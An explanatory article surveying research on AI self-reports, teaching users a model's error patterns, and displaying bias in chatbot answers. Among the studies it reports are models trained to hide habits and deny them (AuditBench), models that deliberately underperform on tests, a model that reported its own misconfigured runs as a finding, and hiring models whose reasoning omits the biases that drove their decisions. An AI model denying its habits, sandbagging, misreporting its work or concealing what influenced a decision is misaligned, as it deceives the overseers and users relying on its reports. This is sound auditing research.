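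In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can write such summaries. They developed a score called SelfReflect. To compute it, they take a new answer from the model and hide one word. A second language model predicts the word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 answers sampled from the first model. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the second model will assign the same probabilities to the possible words both times. The score measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, so lower is better. It agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.69 against 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

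Asking a model directly to summarise its possible answers didn't work reliably. For Qwen2.5 72B, an ordinary answer scored 0.091, a requested summary 0.094, and a summary written after reasoning about the possible answers 0.096. Reasoning models did no better. On 36 per cent of questions, the summary that Qwen wrote after reasoning presented several possibilities even though its sampled answers agreed. An ordinary answer instead leaves possibilities out, because it gives only one answer, and on 46 per cent of questions the samples contained several.

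The score improved to 84 when the researchers instead sampled 20 answers and had Qwen summarise them. This took an average of 4.5 seconds across all the models, compared with 1.6. The model can describe the spread of its own answers when it is given them, just as it could describe anyone else's. Such a summary shows what the model might say, which may not be true, although the summaries included the correct answer somewhat more often than single answers did (76 against 71 per cent).

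### Training a model to report on itself

Ordinary training does not reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies, so developers might try to train it to do so. Blandfort and Pawar first repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues used. Llama 3.3 70B became much better at predicting single responses (from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent), but the average correlation of its direct self-reports rose only from +0.18 to +0.19 on the evaluations used for this comparison. They suggest that a model computes its next response while reading the prompt, so training only has to connect that computation to a report. By contrast, no single computation contains a rate over thousands of situations, so the model can only memorise it.

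They also trained four models directly on their own measured rates of saying yes to questions regardless of content. All four became better at predicting this tendency in new categories of question, but the improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. The training also changed the tendency itself, by amounts ranging from 0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, on a scale where 1 is the difference between never and always. Such a change can make a model's report out of date. For example, a model that gave in to users 40 per cent of the time might learn to report 40 per cent but, through the same training, start giving in only 25 per cent of the time. Measuring again and retraining could close the gap, but each round can shift the behaviour again.

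Models sometimes describe a habit more accurately when developers have recently trained it into them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices called themselves risk-seeking when asked, although nobody had trained them to describe themselves. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), a very small change to a model's weights is enough to produce this effect.

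In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a tool on this ability. They trained nearly 700 versions of one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit. One version played down fire risks, for example, and another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any version. With the adapter attached, each version learned to answer questions such as "Do you have any unsafe behaviors?" by describing its habit. A second stage of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. Because the adapter learned from so many versions, it could also prompt reports from versions it had not been trained with.

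The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits, such as covertly favouring one country's interests, and were trained to deny them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. With the adapter, at least one guess was right in 59 per cent of investigations, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their habit correctly at least once, but each had many chances because it answered many questions. In the Qwen3 family, correct reports of the kinds of habit covered in training rose with model size, from 37.7 per cent for the smallest model to 77.3 per cent for one with 14 billion parameters. Without an adapter, they stayed below 10 per cent at every size.

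The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and 33.0 per cent of the responses reported behaviour of this kind. So did 15.8 per cent of the responses from models with other hidden habits. At these rates, if one model in ten underperformed deliberately, a single report would be correct only about 19 per cent of the time. An auditor would have to collect many responses from a model and compare how often they report underperformance with the rate for other models.

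The adapter is also least reliable for the behaviour that ordinary users care about. It found two hidden habits in 22 and 26 per cent of responses when the researchers added them after training the adapter, but in only 8 and 10 per cent when they were already in the original model. A chatbot's bias against some applicants would probably be of the second kind. When applied to the original Llama model, the adapter often described habits from its training examples that the model didn't have.

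*who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a small exploratory study posted on LessWrong in August 2026, raises further doubts. Adding a fixed pattern to the Llama model's internal activity, to push it towards the persona of a spy, revealed hidden habits about as often as the adapter did. With or without the adapter, supplying a misleading opening for the model's reply made it confess to a habit it did not have almost every time.

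### Deciding whether to act on a report

A user can reasonably act on a self-report that is quick to check. If a chatbot reports that it often miscounts years of experience in overlapping jobs, the firm can recount a few résumés by hand, and if the report is false, the firm has lost only a little time. To test how firm an answer is, a user can ask the chatbot the same question in several separate conversations and compare the replies. This is more informative than asking the chatbot how sure it is, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

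A model's statements about its origins depend on the information its developer has given it. Binder and colleagues point out that when GPT-4o correctly gives its own name, it probably got the name from its training data or from instructions in the prompt. The model may be just as correct about its training, but users should check the developer's documentation.

Denials of bias deserve the least weight, because nearly any chatbot would say that it treats men and women alike. The firm would still have to run matched applications to check. It could then let the chatbot look up the results and quote them to anyone who asks, which would make the chatbot's statements about itself as accurate as the firm's measurements.

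## Teaching users a model's typical errors

The firm could also give its measurements directly to the recruiters who use the chatbot. For instance, when a résumé lists overlapping jobs, the firm could warn them that the chatbot miscounts years of experience on 15 per cent of such résumés. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) call such a statement a behaviour description. With this description, recruiters don't need to work out the pattern from single answers, which people do badly.

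Cabrera and colleagues propose three principles for writing behaviour descriptions. A description should be actionable, so that users know whether to override the system and what answer to use instead. It should be simple, because in an earlier experiment people who saw more detail about a model became worse at noticing its errors. It should also be significant, covering behaviour that is common or has serious consequences, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time. A description such as "Count the years yourself, because the chatbot often gets overlapping jobs wrong" would satisfy all three.

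Developers could instead try to correct the errors they know about, sometimes using people's written explanations. But Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which developers described fixing one problem and then seeing the model fail in unrelated ways. Collecting suitable new training data can also be slow and expensive, and describing the errors to users can protect them in the meantime.

### An experiment with simulated classifiers

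To test the idea, Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person classified 30 items in one of three tasks: judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, sorting satellite images into ten types of scene, or identifying ten species of bird. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI system's answers, and 25 saw those answers and behaviour descriptions for ten of the items. The analysis left out 16 people who failed an attention check or had extremely low scores.

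The AI system was a classifier, which picks a label from a fixed list, and it wasn't real. The researchers made up its answers so that everyone would see the same number of errors:

| Items | Reviews | Satellite images | Birds | AI correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 without a description | Any | Any | Any | 19 of 20 |
| 5 with a description | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Two species of wren | 2 of 5 |
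| 5 with a description | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Two species of woodpecker | 1 of 5 |

The descriptions stated how accurate the system was on that type of review, or how often it confused the two classes of image. Everyone who used the AI system had read that it was 90 per cent accurate, but it was right on 22 of the 30 items, or 73 per cent.

People given the AI system and the descriptions did better than people working alone on two tasks, by about 14 percentage points on reviews (confidence interval 6 to 22) and 8 points on birds (0 to 16). They also did better than the AI system on birds, but on reviews they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. The satellite task showed no significant difference, probably because people working alone were already about 90 per cent accurate.

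Adding the descriptions to the AI system's answers did not make people significantly more accurate overall in any of the tasks. The experiment therefore provides good evidence for the combination of answers and descriptions, but weaker evidence for the descriptions themselves. Most groups had fewer than 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the descriptions.

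The results for particular items are more informative. On the woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI system's answers did worse than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the descriptions avoided this. The descriptions also seemed to make people rely more on the system for items without a warning, where it was nearly always right. On the ordinary reviews, people who saw the system's answers outscored people working alone by about 21 points with the descriptions and 14 without them, though Cabrera and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups with and without descriptions. They suggest that a system appears more reliable when its errors fall into a few predictable groups.

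Accuracy did not improve significantly on the reviews that had a description. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know whether to override an answer that was probably wrong. Yet there were only two possible answers, so if the system is right 20 per cent of the time, the opposite answer is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who reversed the system's answer on all ten of these reviews and accepted it on the rest would have got 26 out of 30 right. Participants may have taken the warning as advice to use their own judgement, but people working alone were only 56 per cent accurate. A description that recommended the opposite answer would have been easier to act on.

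People who saw the descriptions became more accurate as they worked through the review and bird tasks. The trend line rose by about 18 points over the 30 reviews and 9 points over the 30 birds. But the descriptions did not significantly change how much people trusted the system, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again.

### Failure patterns in a language model's answers

The interface in this experiment attached each description to the items it applied to. Someone typing a question into a chatbot usually has to remember the descriptions and recognise when one is relevant. In 2023 Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tried to teach people to do this. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide the method into four stages:

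1. Researchers sort a model's answers to a set of test questions into right and wrong.
2. A program looks for features that the wrongly answered questions share and describes them in words. These descriptions are the failure patterns.
3. People learn the patterns as guidelines, such as not using the model for linear equations in one variable, and practise on some questions.
4. Researchers test whether people now use the model better.

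According to Stringham and colleagues, Mozannar's group found that the teaching made people more accurate when working with an image-recognition system. It did not help when they used GPT-3.5-turbo to answer questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Stringham and colleagues tried to find out which stage was responsible for the failure.

One possibility was that there was nothing to teach, because the errors were spread thinly over too many kinds of question. To check this, they defined two measures of a pattern:

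coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

Suppose a model has made 200 errors, and a pattern fits 30 of them and 30 right answers. The pattern's coverage is 30/200, or 15 per cent, and its error ratio is 30/30, or 1, so the model is wrong on half of the questions that fit the pattern. A pattern needs to do reasonably well on both measures. The pattern "complex problems" might cover most of a model's errors, but it would also fit many right answers.

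The benefit of learning the pattern also depends on how often the model is right elsewhere. If the 200 errors came from 1,000 questions, the overall error rate is 20 per cent. Someone who stops using the model for the 60 questions in the pattern avoids 30 errors but still faces 170 in the other 940, a rate of 18 per cent. Learning a single pattern, even a pronounced one, therefore lowers the error rate only slightly. If the errors came from only 400 questions, the model was wrong half the time overall, so the pattern's error rate would not be unusual.

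The error ratio at which users should stop relying on a model depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, and the user has no other source, relying on the model does more harm than good once the error ratio exceeds 1/*c*. Stringham and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5, at which one answer in three is wrong. This suits a user for whom a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right answer does good. The chatbot's miscounts on résumés with overlapping jobs have an error ratio of only 0.18 (15/85), but if a miscount does six times as much harm as a correct count does good, the firm should still tell recruiters to count those years themselves.

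Stringham and colleagues then looked for patterns among labels that people had already given to test questions, namely the subjects in MMLU and the school curriculum standards in MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 mathematics problems. GPT-3.5-turbo reached the threshold in all five MMLU mathematics subjects and in two health subjects, which together accounted for 36.7 per cent of its errors on health. In MathCAMPS, it reached the threshold on five standards, which accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. They left out one standard on which the model got every problem wrong, because its error ratio would have distorted the comparison, although such a pattern ought to be the easiest to teach users.

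There were therefore patterns to teach, at least for this model. GPT-4o, a stronger model, reached the threshold on only one MathCAMPS standard, which accounted for 11.2 per cent of its errors. One standard is much easier to remember, but even a user who learned it perfectly would be unprepared for nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors.

### Discovering the patterns automatically

Test questions rarely come with such convenient labels, and nobody wants to read thousands of wrong answers for every new model. Stringham and colleagues therefore tested whether four automatic methods could rediscover the patterns they had found from the labels. An AI judge rated how well the generated descriptions matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). A description with a score of 4 is usually detailed enough to teach, while one with a score of 3 often lacks something important and can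 mislead. These are the scores for GPT-3.5-turbo's errors:

| Method | MathCAMPS | MMLU mathematics | MMLU health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show GPT-4o the wrongly answered questions and ask what they share | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| Have GPT-4o contrast the questions answered wrongly and rightly | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| Group similar questions, describe each group and refine the description with counterexamples (Mozannar's method) | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
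| Merge neighbouring groups that contain many errors, then describe them | 3.00 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

The simplest method was the most dependable, and Mozannar's method produced descriptions too imprecise to teach with confidence. Stringham and colleagues conclude that discovery is the weak stage. Adding the model's chain of thought to the methods' input did not reliably help. It sometimes produced descriptions of a problem's complexity or number of steps, which are harder for a user to apply than a topic.

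These scores count only the best-matching description for each known pattern, so a method isn't penalized for also generating ten false patterns, which could mislead anyone who learned them. A method also gets no credit for finding a real pattern that spans several subjects, such as errors on questions containing a negation. The comparison shows which methods can recover a school subject or a curriculum standard from a list of errors, but a useful list of warnings might be quite different.

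### Testing what people learned

Stringham and colleagues also question how Mozannar's group measured success, which was by how accurately people answered questions with the model's help. To score higher, people must recognise when the model is likely to be wrong and also know the right answer. In the pattern described above, the model answers half the questions correctly. If those questions are multiple-choice with four options, someone who follows the guideline and guesses will get only a quarter right, so their score will fall even though the teaching succeeded.

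In one experiment, 20 people looked at 20 MMLU questions and marked whether they would use the AI system for each, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and answered the same questions again. Five of the questions matched none of the patterns they had learned. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 participants were better at anticipating when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant. People without a graduate-level background in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others. The least accurate participant was still right only 25 per cent of the time.

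The lessons used the descriptions that Mozannar's method had generated in 2023. If people could learn from those, poor descriptions can't be the whole reason for the earlier failure, and the way of measuring success may have mattered more. Better descriptions might still have helped, because the effect of the teaching varied greatly between subject categories. Accuracy at anticipating errors rose in ten of the 15 categories and fell in four. It rose from 13 to 87 per cent on global facts and from 60 to 92 per cent on elementary mathematics, but fell from 50 to 8 per cent on machine learning and from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios. Each participant saw only 20 questions, so the figures for individual categories are rough.

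Accuracy improved almost only in subjects that the lessons named. Where it fell, people seem to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't clearly fit. Cabrera's participants couldn't make this mistake, because the interface matched the descriptions to the items. A chatbot could do the same by checking each question against a list of known failure patterns and showing a warning when one applied.

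It is very unlikely that 18 out of 20 people improved by chance, but the improvement may have come from practice rather than teaching, because they had already thought about the same questions once. The experiment needed a second group that went through the questions twice with an unrelated lesson in between. On the questions that matched no pattern, accuracy rose from 0 to 63 per cent, almost as much as on global facts. This suggests that participants changed their general approach, perhaps by choosing "uncertain" less often, as well as learning particular patterns.

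The participants were also unusual. Stringham and colleagues first tried six crowdworkers, but trusted only two to have understood the task, so they recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends instead. These participants could ask about anything they didn't understand, and may have been keen to do well for researchers they knew. Ordinary users get much less help and have less reason to try.

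The new measure counts correct predictions, so it can also penalise people for following the guidelines. On a pattern with an error ratio of 0.5, the model is wrong on one question in three. Someone who follows the guideline and expects an error every time will be right about a third of those questions, compared with about two thirds for someone who ignores it and always expects a right answer. Avoiding the model may still be sensible if errors have serious consequences. As with the prediction tests described earlier, asking people to estimate how often the model is wrong would avoid this penalty.

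### Grouping errors by what went wrong

Most of the text that chatbots write can't be checked against an answer key the way exam answers can. *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for developers that does not need correct answers. A second language model judges each response, giving it a score and a written critique. The tool shortens the critiques of imperfect responses, combines them into a list of recurring issues, and links each critique to the issues it mentions. Developers can then see how common each issue is and read the responses that have it.

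When GPT-4o judged the answers of the model Mixtral 8x7B to school mathematics problems, it found no issue in 78.4 per cent of them. It found calculation errors in 13.2 per cent of all answers, misunderstandings of the problem in 11.8 per cent and mistakes with units in 0.6 per cent. Some answers had more than one type of error. Calculation errors therefore occurred in about 61 per cent of the answers with any issue (13.2/21.6), which is a fairly high share.

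These issues have no error ratio, however, because they describe what is wrong with an answer and not what kind of question leads to the error. A user can't predict which problems will produce a calculation error, but can check every calculation or give the model a calculator. Lists like this are more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding when to avoid a model.

The lists also differ between models. On technical support questions, the judge found issues in 48.1 per cent of Mixtral's responses and 23.4 per cent of Phi-4's. Mixtral often left out relevant links, while Phi-4 sometimes failed to mention that a product didn't support a feature. A warning written for users of one model would be partly wrong for users of the other.

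The quality of the list depends on the judge and its instructions. A judge that lacks the right answer can miss an error or report one that isn't there. If it regularly reports false errors, they may look like a recurring issue. When Yehudai and colleagues gave the judge specific criteria for answers to questions about documents, it found unsupported claims that it had missed with general instructions. The general instructions revealed other problems, such as responses that ended abruptly.

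Twelve AI practitioners and researchers tried the tool and rated it 4.25 out of 5 for saving time, but only 3.83 for trustworthiness. Some found the reported issues vague or couldn't tell which were most serious. The study measured their opinions but didn't test whether they found errors more accurately with the tool than by hand. Ordinary users would probably need shorter, more specific descriptions that indicate how much each error matters.

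### Descriptions of current models

People can also grade a model's work themselves. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although their scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities were about the same. Someone who knew only the index scores would not have expected GPT-6.2 Astra's work to need so much more correction.

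The grading also revealed some typical errors. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Users can easily allow for this preference by not asking a model to choose between its own draft and a colleague's.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published about three weeks earlier, gives more detailed examples from a test of slightly older models. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their response length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but designed a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models generally did better on clearly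 defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

Such descriptions are concrete and easy to understand, but they come from a small set of tasks. The October test had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's staff also decided what counted as good work. A hospital or a law firm would need to run its own test to find out which errors to warn its staff about.

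### How quickly descriptions expire

A description of a model's typical errors can become wrong as soon as the developer changes the model. Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one in a single attempt. A warning against using AI for basic charts would have been reasonable for earlier models, but Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates this step. Fable 5.1 averaged 65 per cent in October and its successor averaged 82 per cent in November, though changes to the tasks or the grading may explain some of the difference. GPT-6 Astra and its successor both averaged 65 per cent, but two models with the same average can make different mistakes.

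An outdated warning can make people avoid a model that has become reliable. Suppose an update reduces the errors in the earlier pattern from 30 out of 60 answers to 3. Someone who still follows the old guideline rejects 57 right answers to avoid 3 wrong ones. The update may also introduce errors that aren't on the list. If Cabrera and colleagues are right that people rely more on a system in cases no warning covers, those who know the old list could be especially likely to accept the new errors.

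Users can't easily tell when a model's typical errors have changed, since a chatbot may look the same after an update. A description of those errors should therefore include the model version and test date. Cabrera and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for each new version and telling users what has changed, which could correct their expectations before they make mistakes. In Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job*, Anson Ho similarly proposes choosing a set of tasks that people regularly do at work and repeatedly testing how well AI systems perform them.

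Repeating the tests takes more answers when the errors are rarer. According to the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting that an error rate has halved from 50 to 25 per cent takes about 55 answers from each version, while detecting a fall from 2 to 1 per cent takes about 2,300. Automatic grading makes this practical where there is an answer key, but grading thousands of reports by hand could easily take longer than the developer takes to release the next version.

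## Showing users a model's bias

Recruiters can check a warning about overlapping jobs by counting the years themselves, but a single mark doesn't reveal bias. A woman's mark of 6 looks the same whether or not the chatbot would have given a man with the same application a 7. To show bias, an interface has to add information. It could show the answer to a matched application, the shares of men and women the chatbot recommends, or the assumptions the chatbot has made about the person.

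### The chatbot's assumptions about the user

A chatbot's answers can depend on what the conversation suggests about the user, such as their age or income. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface with a panel beside the chat window that shows the model's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage for its confidence. The user can also set an attribute, for example gender to male, and have the chatbot answer again.

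The guesses come from linear probes, which read the model's internal activity as Ashok and May's probe did. While a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, the model in this study, the list has 5,120 numbers at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

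p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · x))

Here x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and θ · x is the weighted sum. Training a probe for "female" means finding weights that give a high probability for conversations with women and a low one for others. To take a reading, the program adds the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and applies the probe to the activations at the last token.

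Chen and colleagues could not find suitable real conversations labelled with users' details, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations while playing different kinds of user. On conversations held back from training, the best probes identified gender correctly 94 per cent of the time and the other attributes 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Invented users are probably easier to classify than real ones, because a model playing a woman or a teenager may rely on stereotypes. With real users, predictions of age, gender and education were correct 78 per cent of the time on average after six turns.

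A probe can also detect an attribute that has no effect on the model's answers. To test for an effect, the researchers pushed the activations towards one group or another and asked 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 matched the answers to the right groups 93 to 100 per cent of the time. The model first suggested direct and connecting flights when asked about travelling to Hawaii, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status it claimed there were no direct flights. The attributes can therefore change the answers, although a deliberate push may have a larger effect than the model's ordinary guesses.

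Nineteen people tried the interface, most of them students or researchers with a background in science or technology. They asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Some were surprised that the chatbot made guesses about them at all. Nearly half found biased answers, often by changing a setting. One man had asked for a 10-day itinerary for the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened it to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. These discoveries are useful leads, but each depends on very few answers, so some of the differences could be random.

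The guesses were right more often for men (70.4 per cent, averaged over all turns) than for women (58.6 per cent), though with so few participants this difference is uncertain. Even a wrong guess can help explain the chatbot's answers. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its guesses, but a correct guess can be falsely reassuring, because a chatbot can correctly identify a user as a woman and then give her a less detailed answer than it would give a man.

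Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the guesses. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The users were more curious than distressed. They felt uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them or when they didn't expect the system to use it. A separate program produced these inferences, so they show what a system could work out about someone, but they may not have influenced ChatGPT's answers.

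Other displays describe the chatbot instead of the user. *Neural Transparency* (2025) showed people designing their own chatbots a prediction of each chatbot's personality. It reports that the display increased trust but didn't change people's behaviour as the researchers had expected. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested a display of six traits, including toxicity and sycophancy, with 246 people. The display made them modestly better at anticipating and judging the chatbot's behaviour, and a version that updated at every turn worked better than a fixed one. But the six traits don't include differences in how the chatbot treats groups of people, so the display wouldn't show a woman whether a man would have got a different answer.

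### Stating a known bias beside an explanation

A firm that has measured a bias in its model can tell users about it. How much users need to be told depends partly on how well people can detect bias from explanations alone. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) had 160 people judge the fairness of a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each participant saw six cases with one of four types of explanation. One local type described a change that would have altered the prediction, and the other gave the outcomes of similar past cases. The two global types gave either the weight of each feature or the reoffending rates of different groups in the training data.

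In two of the six cases, the model would have made a different prediction if the defendant had been of another race. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than the others, and local explanations generally widened this gap. The clearest contrast was between the explanation that stated the effect of race directly and the list of weights. But even the direct statement lowered ratings only among people who already thought using race was unfair, and about a third of participants thought it was fair or were neutral. Global explanations made people who already trusted machine learning more confident that the predictions were fair.

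The experiment also made the problem much easier to find than it would be in practice. Race changed the prediction in only 23 of roughly a thousand cases, but participants saw two such cases out of six. Someone who read six cases at random would have about a one in eight chance of seeing at least one of them.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested what happens when people are also told about the bias. Their 350 participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of a deliberately biased model. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, and the other used the applicant's university as a proxy for gender, marking down applicants from women's colleges.

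After judging ten applicants, participants read that the model's acceptance rate for women was about 65 per cent of the rate for men. The statement explained that this ratio should be at least 80 per cent, a threshold from US anti-discrimination law. Some participants in the university version also saw which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The researchers measured the fairness of people's decisions by their parity:

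parity = share of women accepted / share of men accepted

A parity of 1 means equal acceptance rates. The table shows the statistically significant changes.

| Information added | Bias through gender: recognised unfairness | Bias through gender: parity | Bias through university: recognised unfairness | Bias through university: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | More | Fell | No change | Fell |
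| Statement of bias, no explanations | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Statement and college information, no explanations | – | – | More | No change |
| Statement of bias, with explanations | No change | No change | More | Rose |
| Statement and college information, with explanations | – | – | More | Rose |

Explanations alone made people's decisions less fair in both versions. When the model used gender, the explanations helped people recognise the bias, but people still accepted fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise unfair predictions. One participant wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

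The statements helped most when people also had explanations, but much of this benefit came from undoing the harm the explanations had caused. People who had both were better at recognising the bias than people who had neither, but their decisions were no fairer. A lender who knows the overall gap still doesn't know which women the model has wrongly rejected. Some participants also struggled to remember which colleges admitted men.

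The improvements after the statement may have had other causes. All the participants read it before judging the second set of applicants, so there was no comparison group that got more practice without reading it. Participants may also have inferred from the statement what the researchers wanted. Its figures came from only ten applicants. The model had accepted three of five men and two of five women, so accepting one more woman would have removed the gap. The statement was still true because the researchers had built the bias into the model, but a firm would need hundreds or thousands of cases to justify a similar statement.

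*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) also found that detailed labels changed how people saw a chatbot that flattered them, but didn't reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) is more encouraging. One of its warnings told people which side of a question the chatbot's instructions favoured. A firm that has measured a model's bias could likewise tell users which side the model favours.

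### Comparing answers to matched prompts

An interface can also display the answers to two prompts side by side, so that users can look for bias the firm hasn't measured. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a tool for image generators. One of its built-in examples compares "a politician giving a speech" with "a politician's secretary giving a speech". All 11 people in an early study, most of whom had never used an image generator, found side-by-side comparison helpful. Another 45 people then used the finished tool over three weeks to look for harmful bias in Stable Diffusion. Professional developers who reviewed their reports found them useful.

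In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), young people used a similar tool to compare images for prompts such as "boy with a bow" and "girl with a bow". *Seeing Twice* (2025) had 15 users compare images from several models. These studies show that ordinary users can work with side-by-side displays, but images are easier to compare than text. Someone can see at a glance that seven of eight pictures of a doctor show a man, but comparing eight pairs of cover letters takes much longer.

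With text, researchers and developers have mostly made the comparisons themselves, using programs that process thousands of answers. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues sent OpenAI's models the same request under different user names. One request asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects depended on the name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some", so a user who tried only the second wording would have found no bias.

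A second language model judged whether each pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. Random variation can produce a stereotyped pair, such as nursing for Mary and medicine for John, or the reverse, so Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones. For gender, the result was below 0.1 per cent on random English prompts, but above 2 per cent when an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote stories. They could detect some other differences, such as simpler language for one group, only across several thousand chats.

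### Biases that the model doesn't mention

Matched prompts are especially useful when a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested several models on real résumés, changing the names to suggest a different race or gender. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4 chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male ones. The researchers found no mention of race or gender as a factor in its reasoning for the 63 résumés on which the decision changed.

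Arcuschin and colleagues, whose loan example appeared earlier, found similar omissions in other decisions. They counted a bias as unmentioned if the model cited the attribute in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where changing it had changed the decision. In the hiring task, five of seven models had an unmentioned bias of 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points in favour of candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. In the loan task, two models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

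Few users would think to compare formal and informal versions of a loan application. The researchers found this bias by having a language model read 30 of the applications and suggest attributes that might matter. Their program then created matched versions and tested each suggestion on up to 2,500 applications. This search is practical for a developer or firm, which could then show users the results.

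Models also differ in how often they mention a given attribute. GPT-4.1 mentioned one attribute related to race in 6 per cent of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5 per cent. In the loan task, Grok often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Such a remark can reassure a reader, but only a comparison can show whether the background affected the decision.

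### When a reassuring display is wrong

A display may show no bias only because the test was easy. When Karvonen and Marks used short, simple hiring prompts with an instruction to avoid bias, four openly available models had racial gaps of no more than about 2 percentage points. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, even though the prompt still included the instruction to avoid bias.

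Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's company description and required a yes or no answer. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought them back. A firm that tested its chatbot with a simple prompt could therefore give recruiters a reassuring figure that was wrong for the prompt they used.

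A display also covers only the attributes that someone chose to measure. Kruspe (2024), in *Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT for a story about the careers of two friends, one tall and one short. The tall friend became a firefighter and the short one a primary school teacher. One story doesn't establish a bias, but few audits would test for height. An automated search can cover more attributes, but it can still miss biases. Arcuschin and colleagues tested their program by planting 40 hidden biases in a model, and it missed six. Their hiring task also used only a software engineering job, so the results don't show whether the same models would favour women applying to be nurses.

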